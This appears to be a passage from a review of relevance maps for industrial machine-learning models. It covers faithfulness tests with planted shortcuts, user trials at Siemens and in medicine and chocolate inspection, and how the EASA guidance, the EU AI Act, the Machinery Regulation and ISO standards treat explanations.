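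For time series, Turbé and colleagues built artificial signals in which a network has to combine at least two features that vary over time. An earlier benchmark had only shifted the values in part of the signal, which a network can detect from the average alone. They also corrupted random parts of the signals during training, so that the corrupted signals in the later test would resemble the training data. They knew where the features were, but they scored six explanation methods by how the network's output changed when they corrupted the readings each method rated most and least relevant. This avoids assuming that the network used every feature they had planted.

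Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2026), in *ExplainTS*, still describe a lack of standard benchmarks for explaining time-series models. Most researchers retrain their models and recompute the explanations for each study, so a better result may come from a better method or from a different model. *ExplainTS* supplies fixed models and explanations to remove that ambiguity, but keeping the model the same across studies doesn't reveal which features it uses.

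### Vibration and machine sound

A damaged bearing vibrates at frequencies that engineers can calculate from its dimensions and speed, and some studies check whether a map highlights those frequencies. This is like the mask-overlap comparison for photographs, except that a calculated frequency replaces the drawn outline. A match shows that the map agrees with theory, but the network may not follow that theory. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) adds that a map contains no theoretical reference value, so experts typically judge its physical plausibility by eye.

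*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) comes closer to a test with a known answer. It uses simulated signals whose fault logic is fully known, and recordings from the widely used CWRU bearing collection, for which the researchers first had to work out which features belonged to each fault. Even in the simulation, they know how the faults generate the data, but not which features the network uses. It could tell the classes apart using only some of the fault features, so the test still needs an intervention on the trained network.

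*Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) intervenes on the model by covering parts of vibration spectrograms, which plot frequency against time, in order of relevance and at random, and comparing how much the model's confidence falls. The known faults, such as an overtightened spring, were in the circuit breakers, not in the model. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) tests relevance maps for machine sounds by altering whole frequency bands, and states that nobody had done this before for sound-based anomaly detection. Both papers use removal tests, so their results depend on the replacement value, as in any such test.

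An engineer could run a planted-fault test on vibration data without much difficulty. They would add a faint tone at the mains frequency to every training recording of a damaged bearing, train the network, and then add the tone to recordings of healthy bearings. If the network's prediction changed to "damaged" for nearly all of them, a faithful relevance map over frequencies should mark the tone. The engineer would repeat the check on a network trained without the tone to count false alarms. A second version could use a broadband hiss instead of the tone, since maps have tended to miss diffuse shortcuts.

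### What a clean map is worth

Researchers first suspected the horse tag, the aeroplane padding and the fine image detail from a map, then confirmed each suspicion with an experiment on the model. The map did not have to be faithful, because the experiment supplied the proof. A misleading map would have wasted some of the researchers' time.

A normal-looking map gives the engineer no particular experiment to run. The model may have no shortcut, but the image may also lack the feature that triggers it, the shortcut may be too diffuse to see, or the viewer may not recognise it. Suppose one model in five has a shortcut, and inspecting maps raises suspicion about 60% of those models and 30% of clean ones. A normal-looking map then lowers the probability of a shortcut only from 20% to 12.5%. If the shortcut is diffuse and maps raise suspicion about only 35% of the models that have it, the probability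 falls only to about 19%.

To find out how far a map with no sign of a shortcut can be trusted in a particular factory, an engineer can train copies of the model with different planted shortcuts, confirm that each copy relies on its shortcut, and mix them with copies that have no planted shortcut. Inspectors then look at the maps without knowing which copies are faulty. Suppose they catch nine out of ten copies that rely on tags but only one in ten that rely on lighting changes, and seldom suspect a copy with no planted shortcut. A map with no sign of a shortcut is then good evidence that the model doesn't rely on tags, but almost no evidence that it doesn't rely on lighting. The exercise can't measure how well inspectors would catch a kind of shortcut that nobody thought to plant.

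## How relevance maps affect operators and inspectors

Most people who see a relevance map in a factory are deciding whether to scrap a bracket or stop a machine, not checking the model. The map appears on the screen next to the model's output. It can change how much they say they trust the system, how often they agree with it, or how well they tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. These effects are easy to confuse, but only the last is evidence of well-placed reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

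Suppose an inspector judges 100 brackets with the help of a model that is right about 90 of them.

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (90 brackets) | 81 | 85 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (10 brackets) | 5 | 9 |
| Agrees with the model in total | 86 | 94 |
| Decides correctly | 86 | 86 |

The map raises agreement from 86% to 94% but doesn't improve the decisions. If the ten wrong outputs are all defective brackets that the model accepted, the inspector now lets nine of them through instead of five. For any yes-or-no decision, the share of correct decisions is

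correct = a × r + (1 − a) × w

where a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its right outputs that the person follows, and w is the share of its wrong outputs that the person overrules. A trial that reports only agreement mixes r and w together, and a questionnaire about trust measures neither.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

The best evidence in favour of maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, 28 of which showed a missing, wrong or faulty component. All the workers saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and the model's quality score from 0 to 100. They were told that a score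 below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes. Randomly chosen workers also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect.

| | Score only (22 workers) | Score and heatmap (26 workers) | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
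| Typical time per photograph | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |
| "I can trust" the system (1 to 7) | 4.86 | 5.04 | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejected and the share of sound boards that the worker approved. It rose by 7.7 percentage points with the heatmaps, while trust ratings hardly differed. A company that had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the heatmaps made almost no difference.

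Workers with heatmaps were better both at accepting the model's correct judgments and at rejecting its wrong ones, but the first improvement prevented far more mistakes. The model was right about 195 of the 200 boards. Workers without heatmaps wrongly overruled it on about 13 of these, and workers with heatmaps on about 3. On the other five boards, the model passed two defective ones and flagged three sound ones. The percentages imply that workers without heatmaps accepted these errors in 15 of 110 decisions, and workers with heatmaps in 4 of 130. Heatmaps therefore prevented about ten mistakes per worker on boards the model judged correctly, and about half a mistake per worker on boards it misjudged. The second effect is statistically significant across workers, but it concerns the same five photographs, so it is weak evidence about other errors the model might make.

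The main result looks reliable. It held when the researchers included the eight workers they had excluded, mostly for running out of time. They also repeated the task online with 430 people who had no factory experience. Average balanced accuracy was 72.4% without any model, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. Participants overruled 65.8% of wrong outputs when they saw only the score and 79.1% when they also saw the heatmap.

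The heatmaps' role is less clear. The quality score measured how closely a photograph resembled photographs of faultless boards, and the heatmap showed where the resemblance was poor. This is very different from Grad-CAM on a deep network. The map is probably fairly faithful, because it displays much the same comparison that produces the score, but Senoner and colleagues report no deletion test or other check. They also had no group that saw a placebo map. Unlike the score, the heatmap showed workers where to look, so a defect finder with no connection to the model might have helped just as much.

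### Clinicians with faulty models

Senoner and colleagues did use Grad-CAM in a second experiment. They asked 113 radiologists in the United States to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with the help of a network that classified 45 of them correctly. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% without heatmaps to 83.8% with them. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the network's correct outputs (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%).

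By the formula above, ordinary accuracy rose from about 71% to 79%. Accepting correct outputs more often added 8.7 points, and rejecting wrong ones less often subtracted 0.7. The net effect was positive because the network was right nine times out of ten. The radiologists found the same share of lesions in both groups (90.4%), so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. To show that their heatmaps didn't depend on the method, the researchers compared Grad-CAM with two other methods and found average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. However, agreement between methods doesn't test faithfulness.

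Relevance maps did little to protect clinicians from the errors of a model that researchers had deliberately made wrong. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA, gave clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine cases and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. One group of 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations, and another group of 231 saw predictions alone.

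With a normal model and explanations, diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 points higher than without any model. Senoner and colleagues attribute 1.5 points of that gain to the explanations. With systematically biased predictions, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A map that exposes a flaw may therefore not protect its readers, who have to recognise that the highlighted feature is irrelevant and then act on that. The quality testers had the same difficulty, and sometimes recommended dog classifiers even after seeing them highlight the background.

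Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing biased outputs may have lowered the clinicians' trust in the whole system and so reduced the benefit of explanations. That is plausible, but workers on a real production line will also see wrong outputs, and a benefit that disappears when they do has little value. The failure also occurs outside medicine. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments on personnel selection with 1,403 students and human-resources employees and found that explanations did not offset the harm from wrong advice.

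### Predicting what the model will do

Some researchers test understanding directly by showing people an image and its map and asking them to guess the model's answer. Someone who has learned how the model works should guess better than someone who has seen only the image.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of relevance maps for images, including many of this type. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 26 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect in at least one condition, so some studies are counted more than once. Benefits were more common when people judged the model, for example by predicting its answer, than when they judged the image. Maps usually helped people judge the model only when it was wrong, and judge the image only when the model was right.

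If a network correctly labels a picture of a lighthouse, people can guess its answer without a map by recognising the lighthouse, so a map can improve their guess only when the network makes a mistake. However, a map helps an inspector find a scratch when the network has detected it correctly. If the output is wrong, the map points to a place with nothing useful in it. A good result in a prediction test therefore doesn't show that inspectors will make better decisions, and Müller notes that the two kinds of task can give different answers.

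The choice of mapping method mattered little in these studies, and automated measures of faithfulness generally did not predict which maps would help people. But at least 42 of the 68 studies used laypeople and only six used experts in the subject, so the average results may not apply to experienced inspectors.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly finds small effects. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of many experiments on explanations of all kinds. People with a model and explanations did better than people with no support, in data from 4,589 participants. But they did only slightly better than people who saw the model's output alone, in data from 7,706 participants. A manufacturer should therefore not expect a gain as large as the 7.7 points at Siemens by default.

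Recent evidence on professionals comes largely from medicine, so applying it to maintenance engineers, pilots or air-traffic controllers involves some guesswork. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and a smoothed-gradient map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and it may be due to practice or a further look at the scans, because the neurosurgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence.

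*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) tested clinicians who identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. They answered once, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and answered again. Wrong predictions either had no significant effect or misled them, and the trends were similar with and without explanations. The explanations may have been useful in one respect, because clinicians' confidence fell by 0.154 after wrong predictions with explanations and by 0.056 without. However, explanations also came with a larger rise in confidence after right predictions, and the uncertainty in all these figures is large.

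### What a map does to the person reading it

A map could change decisions by directing attention, by giving people a reason to agree, or by taking up their time. Accuracy figures alone can't separate these effects, but eye tracking can help.

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. In the second of two experiments, 30 people, mainly students, had five seconds to find a small fracture in a mould of 81 chocolate bars. Before each image, a simulated model labelled the chocolate faulty or okay. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the label was "faulty". The researchers positioned the boxes by hand, which let them control when the model was wrong and when the model was right but the explanation was wrong.

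| Situation | Errors without box | Errors with box | Time without box | Time with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, alarm, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Fault, alarm, box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Fault, no alarm, so no box | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 s | 3.0 s |
| No fault, false alarm, box on sound chocolate | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |
| No fault, no alarm, so no box | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 s | 3.5 s |

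Only the first two differences in error rates are statistically significant. The boxes almost halved the error rate over all images, from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most boxes were in the right place. A misplaced box nearly doubled the error rate, even though the model's alarm was right. Participants checked the box, saw sound chocolate and often concluded that the alarm was false. They spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and looked at the real fracture in 54% of these trials instead of 75%.

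This is good evidence that a map directs attention and leads people to stop searching sooner. It also shows how an unfaithful map can do damage when the model is working well, by persuading people to overrule a correct output. A faithful map of a model that is right for the wrong reason could have the same effect. A misplaced box may also do more harm when such errors are rare. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research on visual cues in which people relied more on more reliable cues, and so made more mistakes when a cue was occasionally wrong.

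The evidence that maps give people a reason to agree with the model is weaker. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn that convincing but poor explanations can lead people to follow flawed outputs. (One of them, Stefan Feuerriegel, also worked on the Siemens study.) But when a false alarm came with a box around sound chocolate, the chocolate inspectors rejected the alarm as reliably as they did without a box, and a second faster. The radiologists overruled fewer wrong outputs when they had heatmaps, but that result depends on five X-rays.

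Heatmaps did not appear to slow people down in any of these experiments. Siemens workers and radiologists took about as long with heatmaps as without, and the chocolate inspectors were faster with them. Five of the six Siemens workers who failed to finish had no heatmap. But all of these heatmaps highlighted regions of a picture. A ranked list of 52 process variables takes longer to read, and these results don't show whether it is worth the time.

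von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) add another possibility, that explanations change how people judge their own ability at a task. An inspector who feels more capable after seeing a map may overrule the model more often, whether or not the map contained anything useful.

The benefit of relevance maps may depend on how easily people can check what the map points to, which would help explain the conflicting results. A Siemens worker can compare the highlighted spot with a faultless board and quickly see that a component is missing, but a radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still has to decide what it is. If this explanation is right, visual inspection for clear-cut defects is close to the best case for relevance maps. Fault diagnosis from sensor readings is more like reading X-rays, because a technician who sees a high score on a coolant sensor may have to open the machine to find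 out whether it means anything. The explanation fits the experiments, but none of them varied only the ease of checking.

### Designing a user trial

A trial has to include cases in which the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and lists this as a limitation. In such a trial, agreeing with the model always counts as success, so a map that made people accept every output would get a perfect score.

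The wrong outputs should also be numerous and varied. With five, as at Siemens, a single photograph that everyone misjudges changes the result by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points if there are 50. The trial should include missed defects, false alarms and shortcuts such as the chalk circle, as well as right outputs whose map points to the wrong place. Researchers should report the results for each type separately, because an average would have hidden the harm from misplaced boxes in the chocolate experiment.

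A study of relevance maps needs at least three randomly assigned groups of participants. One group sees only the model's output, one sees the output with the real map, and one sees the output with a placebo map, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model. If the real map helps participants no more than the placebo does, any benefit doesn't come from explaining the model.

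*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shows how to make a placebo explanation for tabular data. The researchers shuffled the pairings of patient features and contribution scores, had experts remove any combination that might be clinically plausible, and gave the result to clinicians without telling them it was faulty. They used only ten cases, but the same method would work for a list of sensors. For photographs, a map borrowed from another image is easy to produce, but inspectors may notice that it never fits. An edge detector's output is more convincing and will also mark real scratches. If it helps inspectors as much as the real map does, they needed to be shown where to look, not given an explanation. A trial with deliberately false maps should use stored images, not products on their way to customers, and participants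 should be told afterwards which maps were false.

Participants should be the people who will do the job, working at the normal pace. Asking them for a decision before and after they see the model's output, as in the study of genetic syndromes, shows who changed their mind and in which direction. But it also makes them form their own judgment first, which they may not do on a production line. Using a separate group for each condition, as in the study at Siemens, avoids that problem but needs more people.

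A trial with many wrong outputs makes the model look worse than it is, so raw accuracy in the trial won't match accuracy in service. The formula can correct for this by taking r and w from the trial and a from the production line. In the bracket example, the map raised r from 90% to 94% and lowered w from 50% to 10%. If the model were right 95% of the time, the map would raise the inspector's accuracy by about 2 points. If new lighting reduced the model's accuracy to 80%, the same map would lower the inspector's accuracy by more than 4 points. The calculation assumes that people treat the model the same way however often it fails. Inspectors who see one error a week will probably search less carefully than participants who see one every few minutes, so the trial should finish with a longer run at the error rate expected in service.

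## What regulators and standards ask of explanations

A law or standard can call for an explanation to help a person use and oversee a system, or to help an assessor judge whether the system is fit for use. Suppose a robot arm stops when a camera detects a person. The operator needs to know what the detector can miss and how to stop the arm by hand, while the assessor needs evidence that the detector finds people in that factory's lighting and in the clothing worn there. A manufacturer might offer both the same heatmap. A rough heatmap may help the operator, but the assessor can't treat it as evidence about the detector until someone has shown that it reflects how the detector works.

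Explanations became attractive as evidence because the usual way of certifying software doesn't work for trained models. Aviation engineers write down what a program must do and trace its code back to those requirements. A neural network's weights are set by training rather than written by engineers, so no one can trace them to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a study for Europe's aviation regulator that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

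### Nineteen objectives for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published some of the most detailed guidance on explanations. Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Its use cases include software that looks for damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. The guidance isn't binding, and EASA calls it neither definitive nor detailed. But EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project, so a manufacturer may have to respond to it before any rule exists.

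EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results. Development explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and operational explainability is for end users such as pilots, air-traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. EASA therefore makes both demands, and lists support for certification among the purposes of development explainability. The applicant, meaning the company that seeks approval, has 19 objectives to meet:

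| Objectives | What the applicant should provide | Could a relevance map help? |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to 03 | A list of people other than end users who need explanations, what they need, and the methods chosen | Yes |
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the model's output | No |
| EXP-05 to 08 | Monitoring of inputs, outputs and confidence against stated limits, with records | No |
| EXP-09 | Recorded data that can explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Only later, if an investigator computes one from the records |
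| EXP-10 to 12 | Clear explanations that help the user judge an output | Yes |
| EXP-13 to 16 | A suitable level of detail, the right timing, and more detail on request | Only in how it is presented |
| EXP-17 | Valid explanations | The map would be the thing under test |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Procedures for monitoring alerts, and warnings of unsafe conditions | No |

An applicant could meet about half of these objectives without computing any heatmaps. A warning that today's images are darker than any the model was designed for may be more useful to a maintenance engineer than a heatmap of one image.

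EASA makes learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides. Learning assurance is the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required on new data and in difficult conditions. An applicant therefore can't use convincing heatmaps to make up for an inadequate set of test images. EASA accepts that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough, and expects explanation methods to help.

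Under EXP-02, explanations should at least help to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias, and support the claim that there is no unintended behaviour. Relevance maps are much better suited to detecting bias than to supporting that claim, since a normal-looking map is only weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

Under EXP-03, the applicant should identify and document explanation methods that meet these needs. EASA mentions saliency maps as one option for explaining individual outputs, but calls its list illustrative and says it applies particularly to convolutional networks for images. EXP-03 includes no test of whether a method works, so an applicant could name Grad-CAM in its documentation without having run a deletion test, and an assessor would have no stated ground in EXP-03 for objecting.

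The objectives for end users are more specific. Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the person who receives it can use it to assess whether a decision is appropriate. EASA suggests that the explanation might include the system's goal, the data sources it used, or the weight it gave to each factor, which a relevance map is meant to show. A company could check this objective with a user trial, provided the trial included wrong outputs.

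In EXP-13, EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while those who don't may want more. This makes sense for a pilot with little time, but it could leave people who rely too heavily on a faulty system with the least information about it.

### The undefined word "validity"

Objective EXP-17 comes closest to requiring faithfulness. Under it, the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's task. EASA outlines ways to comply with EXP-11 to EXP-16 but offers none for EXP-17, and the *Concept Paper*'s glossary doesn't define validity.

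An applicant and an assessor could reasonably interpret "valid" differently. Suppose a model looks for cracks in X-ray images of aircraft parts, and experienced inspectors agree that its heatmaps cover the crack in 95 of 100 images. The applicant might call these explanations valid because experts confirmed them. The assessor might call them invalid if erasing the highlighted pixels changes the output no more than erasing random ones. EASA's definition supports the assessor's reading, since an explanation of how an application produces its results ought to match how it actually produces them. But the applicant could reply that no objective mentions erasing pixels, and that the test result depends on what replaces the erased pixels.

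The need for operational explanations also depends on how the user and the system share decisions. EASA sees no need for new explanations at Level 1A, where the system only improves what the user perceives, for example by detecting other aircraft. The need begins at Level 1B, which includes assistants that propose diversion routes. Development explainability applies at every level, and EASA expects to scale it according to how serious a failure would be. EASA allows applicants that can't fully meet the explainability objectives to minimise the remaining risk by other means.

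### Aviation rules in preparation

EASA began turning this guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's summary, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the subjects the notice covers, and quotes EASA as saying that a second notice will connect the new framework to existing aviation regulations. The 2025 notice is not yet binding, and EASA's summary doesn't mention a test of faithfulness.

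EASA (2026) separates the two demands more clearly in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. It describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operating domain, including verification, robustness testing and monitoring. It describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. Explanations therefore fall under information rather than assurance, although authorities also receive them.

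The proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent, and to two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stated knowledge. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the opening chapters, describes the same division between operational and development explainability as Issue 2. In a fully autonomous system nobody needs an operational explanation, so the remaining readers are engineers, authorities and investigators, who are the most likely to treat an explanation as evidence.

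Industry is writing its own aviation standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies responsible, the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation grades functions by how serious a failure would be, from level A, where it could be catastrophic, down to level E, and the first issue excludes levels A and B.

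The first issue of ED-324 leaves out human factors, where EASA places explanations for end users. For safety, the committee takes what it calls a performance-based approach, with thresholds and accepted error rates. The presentation doesn't mention any test of explanations. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

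### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law, and its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. In the Act as adopted in 2024, these include AI safety components of certain products that need third-party assessment, and safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A person detector that stops a robot could be high-risk, while a camera that only rejects brackets with cosmetic scratches usually wouldn't be. Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to aircraft. For aircraft, the Act's requirements apply through aviation rules such as those EASA is now drafting.

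*TRACE* (2026) summarises Article 13 as requiring enough transparency for deployers, the organisations that use a system, to interpret its output, and Article 14 as requiring human oversight, including the ability to override the system. Article 13 also requires the provider to supply instructions that describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output.

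These articles address the first demand. Neither requires a test of faithfulness, and it isn't clear that either requires explanations of individual outputs. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) analysed a draft of Article 13 whose central wording was almost the same as the final version's. They concluded that the draft arguably created no duty to explain, as computer scientists use the term, and that it left the technical meaning of "interpret" open. A provider might satisfy the article with good documentation of what the system does, where it fails and what its outputs mean.

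The Act's requirements for evidence are mostly in other articles. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defines beforehand, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. For the person detector, the provider might set a maximum share of people missed at each distance and then measure the actual share in tests that a heatmap can't replace.

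Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but it is of little use in industry. It covers decisions based on the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and expressly excludes safety components of critical infrastructure. It also doesn't cover AI in regulated products, so a worker injured by a robot can't use it to demand an explanation of the robot's person detector. Where the right applies, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which is a narrower duty than describing how the model computed its output.

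As adopted, the Act applied Articles 13 and 14 to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2027. Article 86 was also due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A manufacturer should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text rather than from older guides.

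The Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, is also binding and applies more directly to factory equipment. It replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027 and requires third-party assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Where relevant, machines with such behaviour must communicate to operators, in an understandable way, what they are going to do and why. For software-based safety systems, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, so that authorities can check conformity.

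Because it includes the word "why", this is one of the few binding requirements that come close to requiring a reason. A robot could meet it with a message such as "slowing down because a person is within two metres", which the control software can produce from the detector's output. The message wouldn't need to show which pixels led the detector to report a person. If the detector mistook a coat on a hook for a person, the message would describe the robot's logic accurately but wrongly report a person nearby.

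| Document | Why it calls for explanation | Binding? | Requires a faithfulness test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Use, oversight and support for certification | No | No, but EXP-17 asks for undefined "validity" |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Use and oversight | Yes, from the dates in force | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | To inform people affected by a decision | Yes, but not for critical infrastructure | No |
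| Machinery Regulation | To inform operators | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | No |

### Technical standards

Laws leave the details to technical standards. Following a standard is usually voluntary, unless a law, customer or contract requires it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes how standards should make the AI Act's general requirements specific. A robustness requirement calls for test suites, fault models and documented acceptance criteria. A transparency requirement calls for user notices, system cards (short descriptions of a system) and logs with specified fields.

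If a standard classes a relevance heatmap as transparency, an auditor may check only that the heatmap and its description are present. If the standard classes it as evidence of how the model behaves, the auditor has reason to ask for a test and an acceptance threshold, which the same heatmap could fail.

The most directly relevant international document is ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, a technical specification on the explainability of AI systems. It describes approaches that different groups, from developers to end users, can use to achieve their aims at different stages of a system's life. This can help a company choose a method, but an assessor can't tell from it whether the chosen method worked on a particular model.

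ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 deals with AI and functional safety, the discipline of making sure that protective functions such as an emergency stop work when needed. It treats transparency and explainability as one property among several that affect safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

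ISO/PAS 8800:2024 organises AI safety in road vehicles around an assurance argument, a structured case that links evidence to safety claims. An explanation can be evidence in such a case, and the developer then has to state which claim it supports. The document covers only road vehicles, so a maker of warehouse trucks could follow its approach but could not claim to comply with it.

An older automotive standard, ISO 21448, gives explanations a stronger role. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), reports that the standard recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts. The paper adds that this analysis can serve as a pass-or-fail criterion in testing.

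This criterion is a clear example of the second demand. But if a heatmap method highlights pedestrians regardless of what the network uses, as an edge detector would, a network that relies on the zebra crossing under their feet would still pass. Fresz and colleagues don't mention any check on the heatmap analysis itself, and without one the criterion may test only whether the maps look right.

### When the parties have opposing interests

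Bordt and colleagues argue that the value of a post-hoc explanation depends on whether its provider and recipient want the same thing. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, both want to find faults, so the developer has good reason to choose the most informative method. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict, as when a bank that has refused a loan doesn't want to give the applicant grounds for a complaint.

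They first argue that explanations are ambiguous, because several can be defensible for the same decision and the recipient usually can't tell whether the provider chose the most informative or the most convenient one. In the two-thermometer alarm example, three correct methods gave three different pairs of scores. Developers who are debugging can look at all three, but a provider with something to lose can choose to show only the one it prefers, without stating anything false.

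Bordt and colleagues argue that testing the explanation doesn't solve this. An outside examiner can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant. They conclude that local post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting legal transparency aims in adversarial settings. In their view, the only way to give the deployer no discretion is to forbid the black box and require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model.

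Bordt and colleagues wrote about decisions about people that are based on tables of personal data, such as loan and university admission decisions. Industrial cases vary more in how far the parties' interests conflict. An engineer looking for shortcuts before release works in a cooperative setting. A supplier seeking approval shares the assessor's wish to avoid accidents but also wants the certificate quickly and at low cost. After an accident, the manufacturer and the injured worker may be as opposed as a bank and a loan applicant. A heatmap that helped the engineer debug the model could therefore be doubtful evidence in court.

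The argument that heatmaps are redundant as proof is strong where the assessor can run the model. Under the AI Act as adopted, the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk products can carry out tests themselves, and can get access to the trained model if other reasonable means of checking aren't enough. To find out whether a person detector depends on high-visibility vests, such a body could photograph people with and without vests and compare the detection rates, without using a heatmap. However, somebody first has to suspect that the detector depends on vests, and a heatmap may prompt that suspicion.

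Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reached a similar position in its January 2025 white paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*. BSI accepts that explanation methods help with discovery in research and with improving models in industry, but it questions whether they can be used securely and reliably in assessment procedures and digital consumer protection. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI white paper on the explainability of artificial intelligence published*, the problems include disagreement between methods and the fact that explanations can be manipulated.

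The white paper has no legal force, but it is partly meant to warn the experts on the committees working out how to apply the AI Act. The doubts it raises concern the second demand. They don't apply when an engineer uses a heatmap to find a fault and then confirms it.

### What 15 experts expected

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in AI, explanation methods and certification. All of them came from or permanently lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland.

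The experts had successfully used explanations to find errors in models, to check during development whether a model's behaviour was plausible, and to understand data better. They also saw high potential for explanations to help AI developers and application specialists communicate. Many chose SHAP because it is free and easy to use, although they knew the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability.

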